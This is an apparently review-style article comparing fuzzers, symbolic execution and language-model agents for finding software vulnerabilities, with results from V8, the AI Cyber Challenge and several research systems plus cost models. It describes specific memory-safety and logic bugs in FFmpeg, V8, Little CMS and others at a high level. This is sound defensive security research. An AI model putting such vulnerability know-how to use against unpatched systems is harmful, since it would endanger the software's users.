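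New bugs are better evidence on this point. In a separate round, the researchers found previously undisclosed logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux eBPF verifier and Caliptra, an open-source security component for computer chips. The eBPF verifier checks small programs before Linux runs them in its core, and the Rust compiler rejects code that breaks the language's safety rules, so both act partly as oracles for other programs. If such a checker wrongly accepts a program, the checker still finishes normally, as the toy parser does with Fault C. An undisclosed bug also has no fixed version to compare with, so somebody has to establish what the correct behaviour would have been.

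## Which bugs each method finds and misses

Groß compared what the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the language-model agent Big Sleep reported on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest code changes and writes a test for any bug it finds. Both report through ClusterFuzz, which does a basic check of each crash and files it in Chrome's bug tracker.

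### Three counts of the same six months

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads the first count partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems. In one case, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. Such problems are real but have little effect on security, so counting only vulnerabilities removes most of them.

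That puts Fuzzilli ahead, but the second count still includes duplicates and reports that needed no fix. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by a crash signature, derived from the functions that were running when the program crashed. If one bug crashes V8 in two slightly different ways, ClusterFuzz may file it twice. It filed one of Fuzzilli's reports on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test no longer caused a crash. A developer had most likely just fixed the same bug under another report.

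Groß therefore calls a vulnerability actionable only if at least one fix refers to it and nobody has marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports are actionable, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's. Groß considers the final count of 45 to 37 roughly a tie. If both systems found vulnerabilities at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

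Only 25% of the specific bugs appeared in both Fuzzilli's and Big Sleep's lists. If that is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the two systems had about 16 in common, while Fuzzilli alone reported another 21 and Big Sleep alone another 29.

Groß thinks this method underestimates the overlap. One likely reason is that when one system reports a bug and a developer fixes it, the other system can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both approaches could in principle find roughly 60% of them. So between 40% and 75% of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, at least for this engine and a fuzzer built specially for it.

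Evidence from other projects is harder to interpret, because developers have usually had years to fix the bugs that fuzzers find easily. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs left in heavily audited code are, almost by definition, hard to find. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes an extreme example. The developer pancake maintains radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, and had tested it for years with fuzzers and other tools. Earlier in 2026, pancake had also fixed all the bugs found by an OpenAI system. Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 more reports, and pancake tested them and found no false alarms. Fuzzing had clearly missed many bugs in radare2, but nobody knows how many the scanner would have missed if it had gone first.

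The bugs may also differ in severity. According to Kovacs (2026), a Google analysis found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. This could partly reflect which code people have the agents examine. The procedure for Mythos Preview, for instance, starts with files that read data from the internet or handle logins.

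### Fixed values and checksums

A fixed value, like the tag that leads to Fault A, is easy to find for any tool that can look it up. A solver gets it from the path constraint, an agent reads it in the source code, and some fuzzers copy it from the comparison. In the Driller experiment, the fuzzer AFL got stuck on 41 of 126 programs, and the solver produced useful new inputs for 13 of those. Team Atlanta reports that its language-model agents exploited 35 of the 46 Java vulnerabilities that the fuzzer Jazzer missed, by satisfying conditions that mutation alone could not. Many of those conditions were probably more complicated than a single fixed value.

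A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from the rest of a file to detect damage. If a fuzzer changes the data, the stored checksum is almost certainly wrong, and the program rejects the file. Coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer to the right value, because the program takes the same branch whether the checksum is wrong by one bit or completely wrong. Testers usually switch the check off in the version under test or have the fuzzer recalculate the checksum after each mutation. An agent can also write a few lines of code to recalculate the checksum.

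This works even for a cryptographic hash, as long as the program hashes data that the tester supplies, because the tester only has to compute the hash forwards. Reversing a hash is as impractical for an agent as for a solver.

### Extreme counts

Some failures occur only when a count is very large. If the file contains the count, as an image file contains its width in pixels, the bug may be easy to find, because many fuzzers routinely try extreme values and a solver can pick one directly. The bug is much harder to find when the program does the counting itself, as with Fault B.

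The FFmpeg bug is of this harder kind. When the decoder smooths the picture, it uses a neighbouring block of pixels only if that block belongs to the same slice of the frame. It checks this in a table of 16-bit slice numbers, but the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit, so a slice's number can reach the value that marks an empty entry in the table. The decoder then treats a neighbour that does not exist as part of the slice and writes outside its buffer.

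Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for the patches, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

The automated tests that ran the faulty line five million times probably kept trying the same few slice numbers. Coverage feedback did not steer the fuzzers toward larger numbers, because an extra slice mostly runs the same code. Copying values from comparisons would not have helped much, because FFmpeg numbers the slices itself and the file has no slice-number field for the fuzzer to change. Symbolic execution would probably have run into path explosion. A reader can compare the two sizes without running the code, though human reviewers also missed the mismatch.

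AFuzz, the system that starts from past bugs, found a similar mistake in V8. Park and Yun explain that Turboshaft, one of V8's compilers, stores the number of inputs to each operation in a program in a 16-bit field, but the code that creates an operation accepts larger numbers and silently truncates them. Later stages then rely on the wrong count and may access memory out of bounds. V8's programmers had written an assertion to catch this, but the released version of V8 omits such checks.

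A fuzzer running the version with assertions would therefore have had an oracle for this bug, but producing a large enough count was difficult. AFuzz started from an earlier bug in Maglev, another V8 compiler that also kept a count in 16 bits. The test for the earlier bug was in JavaScript, while the new bug needed WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers also run. Random changes to the old test would not have produced a test for the new bug.

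Tools that search code for known patterns would have struggled too. The two compilers store the count in different ways, so a precise description of the old bug doesn't match the new one, and a description loose enough to match both would raise many false alarms. AFuzz connected the two bugs based on what the code was doing. But agents don't always make such connections. Big Sleep had found the Maglev bug, yet the one in Turboshaft remained undiscovered until AFuzz found it.

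### State that builds up over several steps

Brute force works well on short sequences of steps. Suppose a service accepts ten kinds of message and fails after one particular sequence of five. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and a fuzzer running 1,600 per second can try them all in about a minute. A sequence of eight takes up to 17 hours. In practice the contents of each message also matter, so the fuzzer needs more attempts. Snapshots like Marchand's let it avoid repeating the early steps. Symbolic execution can work out the contents, but every extra message adds to the path explosion.

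An agent can avoid trying most message sequences if it understands what state the program keeps between messages. The OpenBSD bug depended on three facts about the code, and a fuzzer would have had little feedback to show it was getting closer. Mythos Preview connected the three facts, but in only one of about a thousand runs.

### Timing races

A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and the result depends on which one goes first. SQLite had one in its write-ahead log, where it can record changes before copying them into the main database. The bug existed from 2010 until SQLite's developers fixed it in 2026. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, quotes the developers as saying that they never managed to reproduce it under ordinary conditions. They had to add code that forced the right timing to check that their fix worked.

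SQLite's developers learned of the bug through Tailscale, a company that provides private networks and had six months of unreliable service in 2025. A large user would probably hit such a bug first. Suppose two operations each start once a second at random moments, and a fault occurs only if the second starts within a microsecond after the first. One machine would hit the fault about every 12 days, and a thousand machines together would hit it about every 17 minutes.

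Coverage doesn't help much with races, because the same code runs whether the timing is safe or not. A tool that tries every possible order of steps soon has too many to check. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of twenty steps each in about 138 billion.

A fuzzer can still find races if it varies the timing as well as the input. An engineer at Antithesis had Claude set up the faulty version of SQLite in the company's test system. Claude also wrote a simple test program that wrote to the log while copying from it, and general checks, such as whether the database had lost a saved change. The first run exposed the bug within 15 minutes, and the fixed version passed the same test. This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product, and the engineer already knew which part of SQLite to test. But the checks and the test program were generic, so a tester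 could have written them without knowing about the bug.

An agent that only reads code might notice that two operations need a lock to stop them from running at the same time. It would still have trouble confirming the suspected bug, because an ordinary test might run for days without the operations overlapping in a way that triggers it.

### Interactions between features

Two features can each work correctly alone but fail together, and coverage does little to steer a fuzzer towards combining them. Slides from a 2023 talk at the security conference HITCON describe the programs a fuzzer generates as basically one mutation away from those in its pool, so it may miss a bug that needs several unusual features at once. Ganguly and Menzies (2025) also criticise the reliance on coverage and use a language model to derive warning signs from V8's past bugs. The model proposed 115 signs in a program's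 code and 49 in its behaviour, and they selected a smaller set from these.

Still, there are often few enough small combinations for a fuzzer to try them all, including ones nobody has reason to suspect. A language with 500 operations has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million sets of three. At 1,600 tests per second, trying every pair once takes 78 seconds, and trying every set of three takes 3.6 hours. Real testing takes longer, because the operations must also act on the same data in the right order.

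A fuzzer can find bugs in how two features interact only if it can generate both features. Most fuzzers for JavaScript engines have concentrated on JavaScript and neglected its interactions with WebAssembly. *Fuzzing JavaScript Engines by Fusing JavaScript and WebAssembly* (2026) presents Mad-Eye, a fuzzer that combines code from both and found 21 bugs in the engines of Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Once the researchers had noticed the gap, they didn't need to predict which combinations would fail.

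An agent instead tests combinations it has some reason to suspect, which saves many tests when its suspicions are good. Symbolic execution is less promising here because a JavaScript engine is very large and each feature adds more execution paths.

### Configuration errors

Some bugs occur when the code itself is correct but is misconfigured or connected to the wrong thing. Fuzzers can miss these bugs because they normally test one configuration at a time, and a setting that fails to block something unsafe may not cause a crash. Big Sleep could find this kind of bug in V8 because it reads the code that is supposed to enforce the setting. A tester could use a fuzzer or a solver to vary the settings, but would still need a rule for which combinations the program must refuse.

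How a harness calls the code also affects which bugs it finds. Google's automatically generated harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in a function of the cJSON library that already had its own harness.

### Logic bugs

The clearest measurement for bugs that cause no crash is Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs. Reading the code worked far better than fuzzing, even when the researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke. But fuzzing's poor result may depend on the kind of program. Anthropic argues elsewhere that property-based testing suits many of the logic bugs that cause security vulnerabilities. Its example is smart contracts, blockchain programs that can hold and transfer money, where almost all the vulnerabilities it had found came from logic bugs. A rule such as "nobody can withdraw more than they paid in" would be easy to state and quick to check on random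 transactions.

The boundary between logic bugs and memory-safety bugs is also less clear than in the toy parser. Park and Yun count the Turboshaft truncation as a logic bug, although it leads to forbidden memory access. They cite V8's developers, who say that vulnerabilities in the engine rarely start as memory errors. Usually the engine analyzes a program incorrectly, and an attacker can turn that mistake into memory corruption. Fuzzilli has therefore probably found many bugs that began as logic errors. A fuzzer can find such a bug when the mistake eventually breaks something that the fuzzer's oracle checks.

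### Bugs that nobody would think to suspect

Agents choose what to test, so they may overlook a fault that gives no reason for suspicion. A fuzzer can find such faults because it alters inputs without first working out which changes will matter. In 2007, for example, the fuzzer zzuf crashed Firefox by flipping some bits in an image file.

*Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes a developer's search for bugs in the compiler for the Gleam programming language. The developer first asked a language model to read many past bug reports and think hard about what else might go wrong. The model tried elaborate combinations of Gleam's features and, after about $20 of use, found one bug, which Gleam's developers fixed right away. The developer compared this to pulling a slot machine's lever.

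The developer then generated random but valid Gleam programs. Gleam can translate the same program into JavaScript or Erlang, so a tester can run both versions and report any difference, without guessing in advance which programs the compiler will get wrong. Random inputs are also fast to run. In a preliminary test of the parser, which did not use valid programs, a fuzzer ran more than 18,000 inputs in about a second. One developer's $20 experiment is only anecdotal evidence about language models, though, and an agent with a larger budget might have found much more.

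matklad's fuzzer for regular expressions is a clearer success, because it found an unexpected bug before the one matklad was looking for. matklad recommends treating every bug that escapes a fuzzer as a bug in the fuzzer too. The programmer should first change the fuzzer so that it can find that bug and related ones, and only then fix the original mistake. That way, a bug that nobody suspected the first time can lead to a search for others like it.

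The table below compares the three methods on each kind of bug. Judgements marked M rest on a published experiment or a production record, and those marked A rest on argument, sometimes illustrated by a single bug. Only eight of the 24 judgements are marked M, and the experiments behind them used different programs, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Kind of bug | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Symbolic execution | Language-model agents |
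|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | often gets stuck unless it can copy the value (M) | good while the path is manageable (M) | good, including on more complex conditions (M) |
| Checksums | poor unless the tester switches off or recalculates the check (A) | workable for ordinary checksums, poor for cryptographic ones (A) | good if the agent can calculate the value forwards (A) |
| Extreme counts | poor when the program does the counting (A) | good for a number stated in the input, poor for long loops (A) | good if the agent notices the limit (A) |
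| Multi-step state | good for short sequences, better with snapshots (A) | poor as messages multiply the paths (A) | good in some cases, but may take many attempts (A) |
| Timing races | poor unless the tool also varies the timing (A) | poor, because there are too many possible orders (A) | can suspect a race, but has trouble confirming it (A) |
| Feature interactions | good if the fuzzer can generate all the features (M) | poor in very large programs (A) | good for combinations the agent has reason to suspect (A) |
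| Configuration errors | poor outside the configurations under test (A) | poor without a rule for which settings are safe (A) | found many in V8 (M) |
| Logic bugs without a crash | found 0 of 21, or 1 with the rule supplied (M) | found 0 of 21; the engine confirmed 2 with the rule supplied (M) | found 11 of 21 by reading, or 20 with the rule supplied (M) |

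## Combining the methods

In 2016, Driller combined a fuzzer with a solver by having them exchange inputs. Newer hybrids add language models and also exchange things such as harnesses, suspected bug locations, constraints and assertions. Several of these newer systems grew out of a DARPA contest, and an earlier DARPA contest supplied Driller's test programs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 and held the final in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others only a recent change. To prove it had found a vulnerability, a system submitted an input that triggered it through a given harness, which made false alarms unlikely.

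Team Atlanta won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams relied mostly on traditional tools at first because the models of the time were weak. By the final, they used much more AI, and the finalists' systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

Fuzzing was still central to the winning system, Atlantis. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of fuzzers and concolic executors supported by language models. The models wrote seeds, chose targets, and built inputs for dangerous code that the fuzzers had reached but could not trigger.

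Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FuzzingBrain V2* that Atlantis found 29 of the 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities in the final's dataset. Their own first system, which came fourth, found 14. They attribute most of the misses in three projects to trouble building the software, so the scores do not measure only how well each system could search.

### Harnesses

A model can help a fuzzer just by writing a better harness, the code that determines how the software under test is called. Google used a model to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, and an ordinary fuzzer then searched for failures.

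Sheng and colleagues give an example from a mature library that converts text between encodings. The existing harness called the standard conversion function, which always reserves enough memory for its output. The bug was in a variant that writes into a buffer supplied by the caller. This variant wrote some output before checking whether it would fit. An agent flagged the variant as risky, and the system generated a harness that supplied very small buffers. It confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes, and the maintainers fixed it within a week.

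Symbolic execution also needs harnesses, which can start in the middle of a program. For Fault B, a harness could skip the loop and start KLEE at the last counting step, with the stored count as an unknown number. KLEE would then find the overflow at once instead of running into path explosion. But someone would still have to check that a real file can contain that many entries.

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAILOR, a system that automates this. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, flags suspicious places. For each one, a language model writes a harness that sets up the necessary data and replaces irrelevant code with simple stand-ins. The model then corrects the harness using compiler errors and KLEE's results. If KLEE finds a memory error, SAILOR replays the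 input against the unmodified library under AddressSanitizer.

On ten projects with 6.8 million lines of code, the static analyser's findings led to 87,385 targets. KLEE reported errors for 1,345 of them, and the replays confirmed 379 distinct bugs. The best of five baselines, a Claude Code agent with full access to the code, found 12. KLEE with 86 harnesses, most converted from OSS-Fuzz, found none. SAILOR without the static analyser found 31.

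These totals probably overstate the practical difference. The replay still calls an internal function with data that the harness built, so a crash does not show that any real file could produce that data. SAILOR also confirmed nothing in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite. None of its OpenSSL harnesses compiled, and SQLite's internal functions needed a valid open database, which the harnesses could not recreate.

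### Seeds and near misses

Gondar, which Team Atlanta built for the contest, runs agents and the fuzzer Jazzer at the same time, and they exchange inputs. Gondar looks for vulnerabilities in Java programs at sinks, which are calls that become dangerous if an attacker controls their input, such as a call that runs a system command. Jazzer's sanitizers check these calls, much as AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses.

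Gondar first lists all the sinks in a program, usually thousands. Ordinary filters and an agent reduce these to a few hundred while keeping over 96% of the exploitable ones. A second agent reads the code leading to each sink and writes inputs meant to reach it. A third revises the inputs that reached a sink until a sanitizer reports a failure. Jazzer uses all these inputs as seeds, including the failed attempts, and any input that reaches a sink goes to the third agent.

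The team tested Gondar on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. With 3 cores and 12 hours per target, Jazzer alone exploited 8. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computation, it still exploited 8. The larger run reached 29 of the vulnerable sinks instead of 26 but could not exploit the extra three. On half the targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes.

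Gondar exploited 41 vulnerabilities with its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 27 with the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The agents and Jazzer exploited seven vulnerabilities only by working together. For one in Apache ZooKeeper, an agent produced an archive file that was almost right, and Jazzer then mutated it to trigger the sanitizer. In a separate comparison, removing the agent that reaches sinks cut the number of vulnerabilities reached from 42 to 29, and removing the agent that exploits vulnerabilities cut the number exploited from 37 to 18.

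Gondar's developers also built the benchmark, so it may suit Gondar. Only 19 of the 54 vulnerabilities came from real software. Another 20 came from the contest that Gondar was designed for, and the developers planted the other 15, modelling them on real bugs. Gondar must have exploited at least six of the 19 real ones, but the totals don't show whether it beat Jazzer on those. Gondar has also found at least four previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects, three of them during the contest.

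### Suspected locations

A language model can also guide a search tool. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes KLEECopilot, which does this for KLEE. The model reads the source code and marks lines that look vulnerable. When choosing which path to continue, KLEE prioritizes the one with the fewest steps left to a marked line. It also tries to leave loops that contain no marked lines, since these can use up the whole search.

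In five ten-hour runs on each of 11 programs, KLEECopilot found 87 distinct errors. Random path selection, one of KLEE's built-in strategies, found 81, and a recent method that uses the structure of the program found 70. The gain over random selection is small and depends on the whole design. Versions with one part removed or replaced found only 54 to 61 errors. The model's marks can also direct KLEE away from code that contains errors. Depth-first search found six errors that the other leading strategies missed, some of them in a recursive part of the assembler NASM that the model had not marked.

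Marks would probably not help with Fault B. The tool removes a mark once KLEE reaches the marked line, which in the toy parser would happen at the first entry, 65,535 entries before the fault.

FuzzingBrain V2 gives its agents and fuzzers a fuller description of each suspected bug. The description locates the bug by its place in the program's logic, because models often get exact line numbers wrong. One agent generates these descriptions freely, and another discards those it rejects with high confidence. A third writes code that generates test inputs. If an input fails to trigger the bug, a fuzzer starts mutating it while the third agent works on the next attempt. A second fuzzer searches more broadly in the background, using model-written seeds, some based on the discarded descriptions.

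The system found 36 of the 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the contest. Sheng and colleagues also ran it with parts missing:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the agent that checks suspicions | 30 |
| Without dividing the code by feature | 29 |
| Without tools that show what ran | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer for individual suspicions | 19 |

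The last row reflects more than the value of mutation, because that fuzzer also runs the agents' own inputs, and without it the agents cannot confirm a suspicion. The background fuzzer was the first to find 21 of the 36 vulnerabilities, but removing it reduced the total by only one, so the other parts could find nearly all of them too.

Comparing the 36 directly with Atlantis's 29 would be unfair, because Sheng and colleagues gave FuzzingBrain V2 the harness and sanitizer that would expose each vulnerability, while the contestants had to try every combination. FuzzingBrain V2 also used models released after the final. In 19 real projects, it found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of these and fixed 23 by the time the paper was written.

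Directing a fuzzer to particular code can also help it find timing races. Bajaj and colleagues describe a race in Linux's networking code that survived more than four years of fuzzing and review, until March 2026. It required one thread to send data while another changed the network configuration. An agent identified related functions on both sides of the race and directed the fuzzer to them, and the fuzzer then triggered the bug. The agent also worked out the cause from the crash report, after several hours and many failed attempts.

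### Constraints

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models*, Nong and Cai (2026) use language models to extract and solve path constraints, the step that normally defines symbolic execution. Their system, PoVGen, takes a reported vulnerability and tries to produce an input that triggers it.

In Nong and Cai's system, one model predicts the line where the failure will occur. The system then samples up to 200 paths to that line, favouring branches that lead closer to it. A second model writes out each path's constraints, and a third writes a Python script that generates a matching input. If the third model fails, a conventional solver takes over. Nong and Cai trained the second and third models on about 26,000 small programs, using constraints from KLEE and solutions from a solver.

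The evaluation of PoVGen used 490 memory-safety vulnerabilities, sampled at random from a collection of bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found. An attempt counted as a success only if it caused a failure of the same type and at the same location as the original.

| Method | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
|---|---|
| PoVGen, given the patch | 78.98% |
| PoVGen, without the patch | 65.10% |
| libFuzzer | 50.20% |
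| AFLGo, a fuzzer that aims for chosen lines | 44.49% |
| AFL++ | 40.61% |
| KLEE | 2.45% |

The fuzzers and KLEE each had three runs of up to a week, and a bug counted as reproduced if any run triggered it. The fuzzers started from each project's own seeds, while PoVGen had none. But the test measures how well a tool reproduces a particular bug, and PoVGen had more information about that bug. Besides the patch, the model that extracts constraints used a description of the vulnerability, which libFuzzer and KLEE cannot read. Fuzzing had originally found all 490 bugs, so the results do not show that fuzzers cannot find half of them.

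Most of PoVGen's success came from the trained models. Without the conventional solver, it still reproduced 76.5% of the bugs. When Nong and Cai then replaced the two constraint models with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, the figure fell to 59.4%. It was 24.3% with the small Llama model they had started from, before they trained it. PoVGen's much larger training set may have made a difference, since GPT-4o had done poorly at imitating KLEE after training on 80 programs, but the tasks were different.

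PoVGen's inputs also helped check patches. For six supposedly fixed vulnerabilities, the inputs still crashed the patched software, and the maintainers have since corrected all six. Inputs for old bugs exposed five previously unreported vulnerabilities in newer versions of the same projects.

Constraints can help an agent discard bad ideas too. Bajaj and colleagues had agents look for bugs in Windows drivers, and most of the agents' hypotheses were wrong. The agents then wrote scripts for a symbolic execution tool to check whether the suspected condition could occur, following function calls at most three layers deep. This ruled out many false alarms, such as when an agent had overlooked a bounds check in another function. Confirming a bug with a specific input rarely worked, but when it did, the bug was very likely real.

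### Invariants

An agent can miss a bug because it wrongly decides that some code is safe. Most systems test only the code an agent suspects, so they don't check this decision. Luo and colleagues' Code-Augur makes the agent write down why it thinks the code is safe as an invariant, a condition that should always hold at that point in the program. Code-Augur inserts the invariant as an assertion, and a fuzzer searches for an input that violates it.

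They illustrate this with a vulnerability from the AI Cyber Challenge in Little CMS, a colour-management library. An image's pixel format and its colour space must agree on the number of colour channels. One function appears to enforce this, so an agent might consider the code safe and write the invariant "the two channel counts are equal". But the function also accepts a wildcard format without comparing the counts. A fuzzer could break the invariant with a file that gives one count as 13 and the other as 1. This is easier than causing the crash, which happens only later, when another part of the library reads 13 channels from a 4-byte buffer.

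When the fuzzer breaks an invariant, a model decides whether the fuzzer has found a real bug or the invariant was too strict. If it was too strict, the agent corrects it and the fuzzer tries again. If the fuzzer never breaks the invariant, it stays in the code and can catch later mistakes, though passing the fuzzer's tests does not prove that it always holds.

For invariants that compare two numbers, the fuzzer can also get feedback on how close it is to breaking them. This might not help much with Fault B, because the feedback groups distances into ranges that get wider as the distance grows. If each range is twice as wide as the one before, the fuzzer could need tens of thousands of entries before the feedback showed any progress.

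Fault C suits this method much better, since a fuzzer can easily find it once the parser contains an assertion about ownership. The agent would still have to think of that assertion, though. Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur on known vulnerabilities with recorded triggering inputs, so their results give little evidence of how often an agent would come up with one like it.

On two benchmarks containing 63 vulnerabilities, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, depending on the comparison. With so few vulnerabilities, the smaller gains may be only a few bugs. Code-Augur also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed.

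### Do strong agents still need a pipeline?

Most of these systems assign each part a fixed role in advance. A strong agent that can run a fuzzer or a solver itself could decide this case by case. In the most direct test, by Park and Yun, a single agent found eight new bugs and AFuzz's four-agent pipeline found nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Park and Yun also warn that design choices may not carry over to the next generation of models.

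Agents may also be able to replace missing parts of a pipeline. Bajaj and colleagues told an agent to examine a closed-source Apple driver with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, but the decompiler was not running. The agent switched to a simpler tool and still found problems. The researchers still recommend a structured workflow of several steps over simply asking an agent to find vulnerabilities.

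Other comparisons favour fixed pipelines. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the contest's 40 vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 26, even though Claude Code was given the right harness and sanitizer and up to two hours of human guidance per task. Code-Augur also beat Claude Code when both used the same model. But in each case the researchers were comparing their own system with a general-purpose agent, and their system also had specialised tools. These tests therefore can't show whether the fixed division of work helped, or whether an agent with the same tools and time would have done as well.

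Giving an agent a tool is not always enough. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, Mythos 5 did far worse by fuzzing than by reading the code, even when it had the rule that the bug broke.

Better models can also improve a pipeline without changing its design. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that sets up and runs fuzzing campaigns for software libraries. Replacing its model, DeepSeek V3.2, with GLM-5.2 while keeping the same workflow led to 18% more branches being covered across 20 libraries. So where pipelines are ahead, a single agent can catch up only by gaining more from each new model than the pipeline does.

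## What each search costs

A tester with a limited budget has to consider the cost per bug as well as the number of bugs a method finds. A fuzzer's tries cost very little but nearly always fail, while an agent's tries cost dollars and fail less often.

### Price per try and chance of success

Suppose each try costs *c* and finds a particular fault with probability *p*, independently of the other tries. The search takes 1/*p* tries on average, so its average cost is *c*/*p*. A method that costs *k* times as much per try therefore has a lower average cost only if each try is more than *k* times as likely to find the fault.

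The prices and the agent's chances in this example are invented. One dollar buys 100 million fuzzer inputs, and one agent run costs $20, the same as 2 billion inputs.

| Fault | Fuzzer's chance per input | Fuzzer's average cost | Agent's chance per run | Agent's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shallow crash | 1 in 1 million | 1 cent | 1 in 2 | $40 |
| Fault A, with the tag compared as one number | 1 in 4.3 billion | $43 | 1 in 2 | $40 |
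| The same fault behind a 6-byte tag | 1 in 281 trillion | $2.8 million | 1 in 2 | $40 |
| Fault C, with an oracle that detects only crashes | 0 | no budget is enough | 1 in 10 | $200 |

For the shallow crash, an agent's run is 500,000 times as likely to succeed as a fuzzer's input, but the fuzzer is still 4,000 times cheaper. Adding two bytes to the tag makes the agent the cheaper option, because it makes guessing 65,536 times as expensive and hardly affects an agent that reads the tag in the source code.

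In the last row, *p* is zero for a whole class of bugs, so brute-force search can't find them however little each input costs. Even an agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs is cheaper for that class.

Averages can mislead here. About 5% of searches cost more than three times *c*/*p*, and some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose each run costs $20, and an agent finds one bug in half its runs and another in 1% of them. Its average chance of finding a bug is about one in four, which gives an expected cost of $78 per bug. But the expected costs for the two bugs are actually $40 and $2,000, an average of $1,020.

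### How long a systematic tester can spend on each test

Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, worked out how slow a systematic method can be before random testing beats it. They assume the input space divides into *k* classes, and that within each class either every input fails or none does. Nobody knows in advance which classes fail, but with either method, the tester can always tell whether an input has failed.

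The ideal systematic tester picks an untested class at random each time and tries one input from it, which takes *c* units of time. The random tester picks any input, often from a class it has already tested, and takes one unit per test. A tester's confidence *x* is the share of the input space that lies in classes it has tested.

Random testing reaches confidence *x* sooner, on average, once *c* exceeds

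1 / (e·*x*·(1 − *x*)), where e ≈ 2.718

For 90% confidence the bound is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41.

The bound comes from comparing the two testers' times. To reach confidence *x*, the systematic tester needs about *kx* tests, which take *ckx* units. After *n* random tests, a class that makes up a share *s* of the input space is still untested with probability about e^(−*ns*), so it contributes about *s*·e^(−*ns*) to the untested share. This contribution is at most 1/(e*n*) for any *s*, so the *k* classes together contribute at most *k*/(e*n*). The random tester therefore reaches confidence *x* within about *k*/(e(1 − *x*)) tests. Setting that equal to *ckx* cancels *k* and gives the bound.

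A higher confidence target allows more time for analysis. The bound is 37 at 99% and 368 at 99.9%, because random tests mostly land in the large classes and rarely reach the small ones. Real tools can only approximate the classes, so they test some repeatedly and miss others. To break even, they have to take less time than the bound allows.

But a tester could reach 99.9999% confidence in this sense without ever triggering a rare fault such as the toy parser's Fault A. Böhme and Paul prove a separate bound for finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time, and it allows the systematic tester much more time per test when faults are rare. Running 973 million random inputs over a week has about a 20% chance of triggering Fault A. If the parser had 1,000 classes (an invented number), the systematic tester would get the same chance by testing 203 of them, and could spend almost 50 minutes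 on each.

The ideal tester chooses its next class at random, whereas Mythos Preview starts with the files it ranks as most likely to contain bugs, so neither bound is conclusive for code-reasoning agents. If that ranking is better than random, an agent can be slower than the bounds allow and still compete with brute-force search.

### Each new bug costs more than the last

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what happens when a tester adds machines. They ran the fuzzers libFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four CPU-years.

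Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. In one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in 5 hours 40 minutes. But to find more bugs in the same time, each further increase in the number found required multiplying the number of machines, for example doubling it.

Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets by dividing all the times in recorded campaigns by the number of machines. This assumes that every machine receives every discovery immediately. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so a real search would take more machine time.

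Their explanation is that bugs differ enormously in rarity. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

A bug is likely to turn up once the number of inputs, *n*, reaches about 1/*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers it. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the easiest bug, and each further bug is ten times rarer. Finding one more bug then takes roughly ten times as many inputs. At an invented price of $1 per 100 million inputs, finding the first bug costs about one cent, the third about $1, and the tenth about $10 million.

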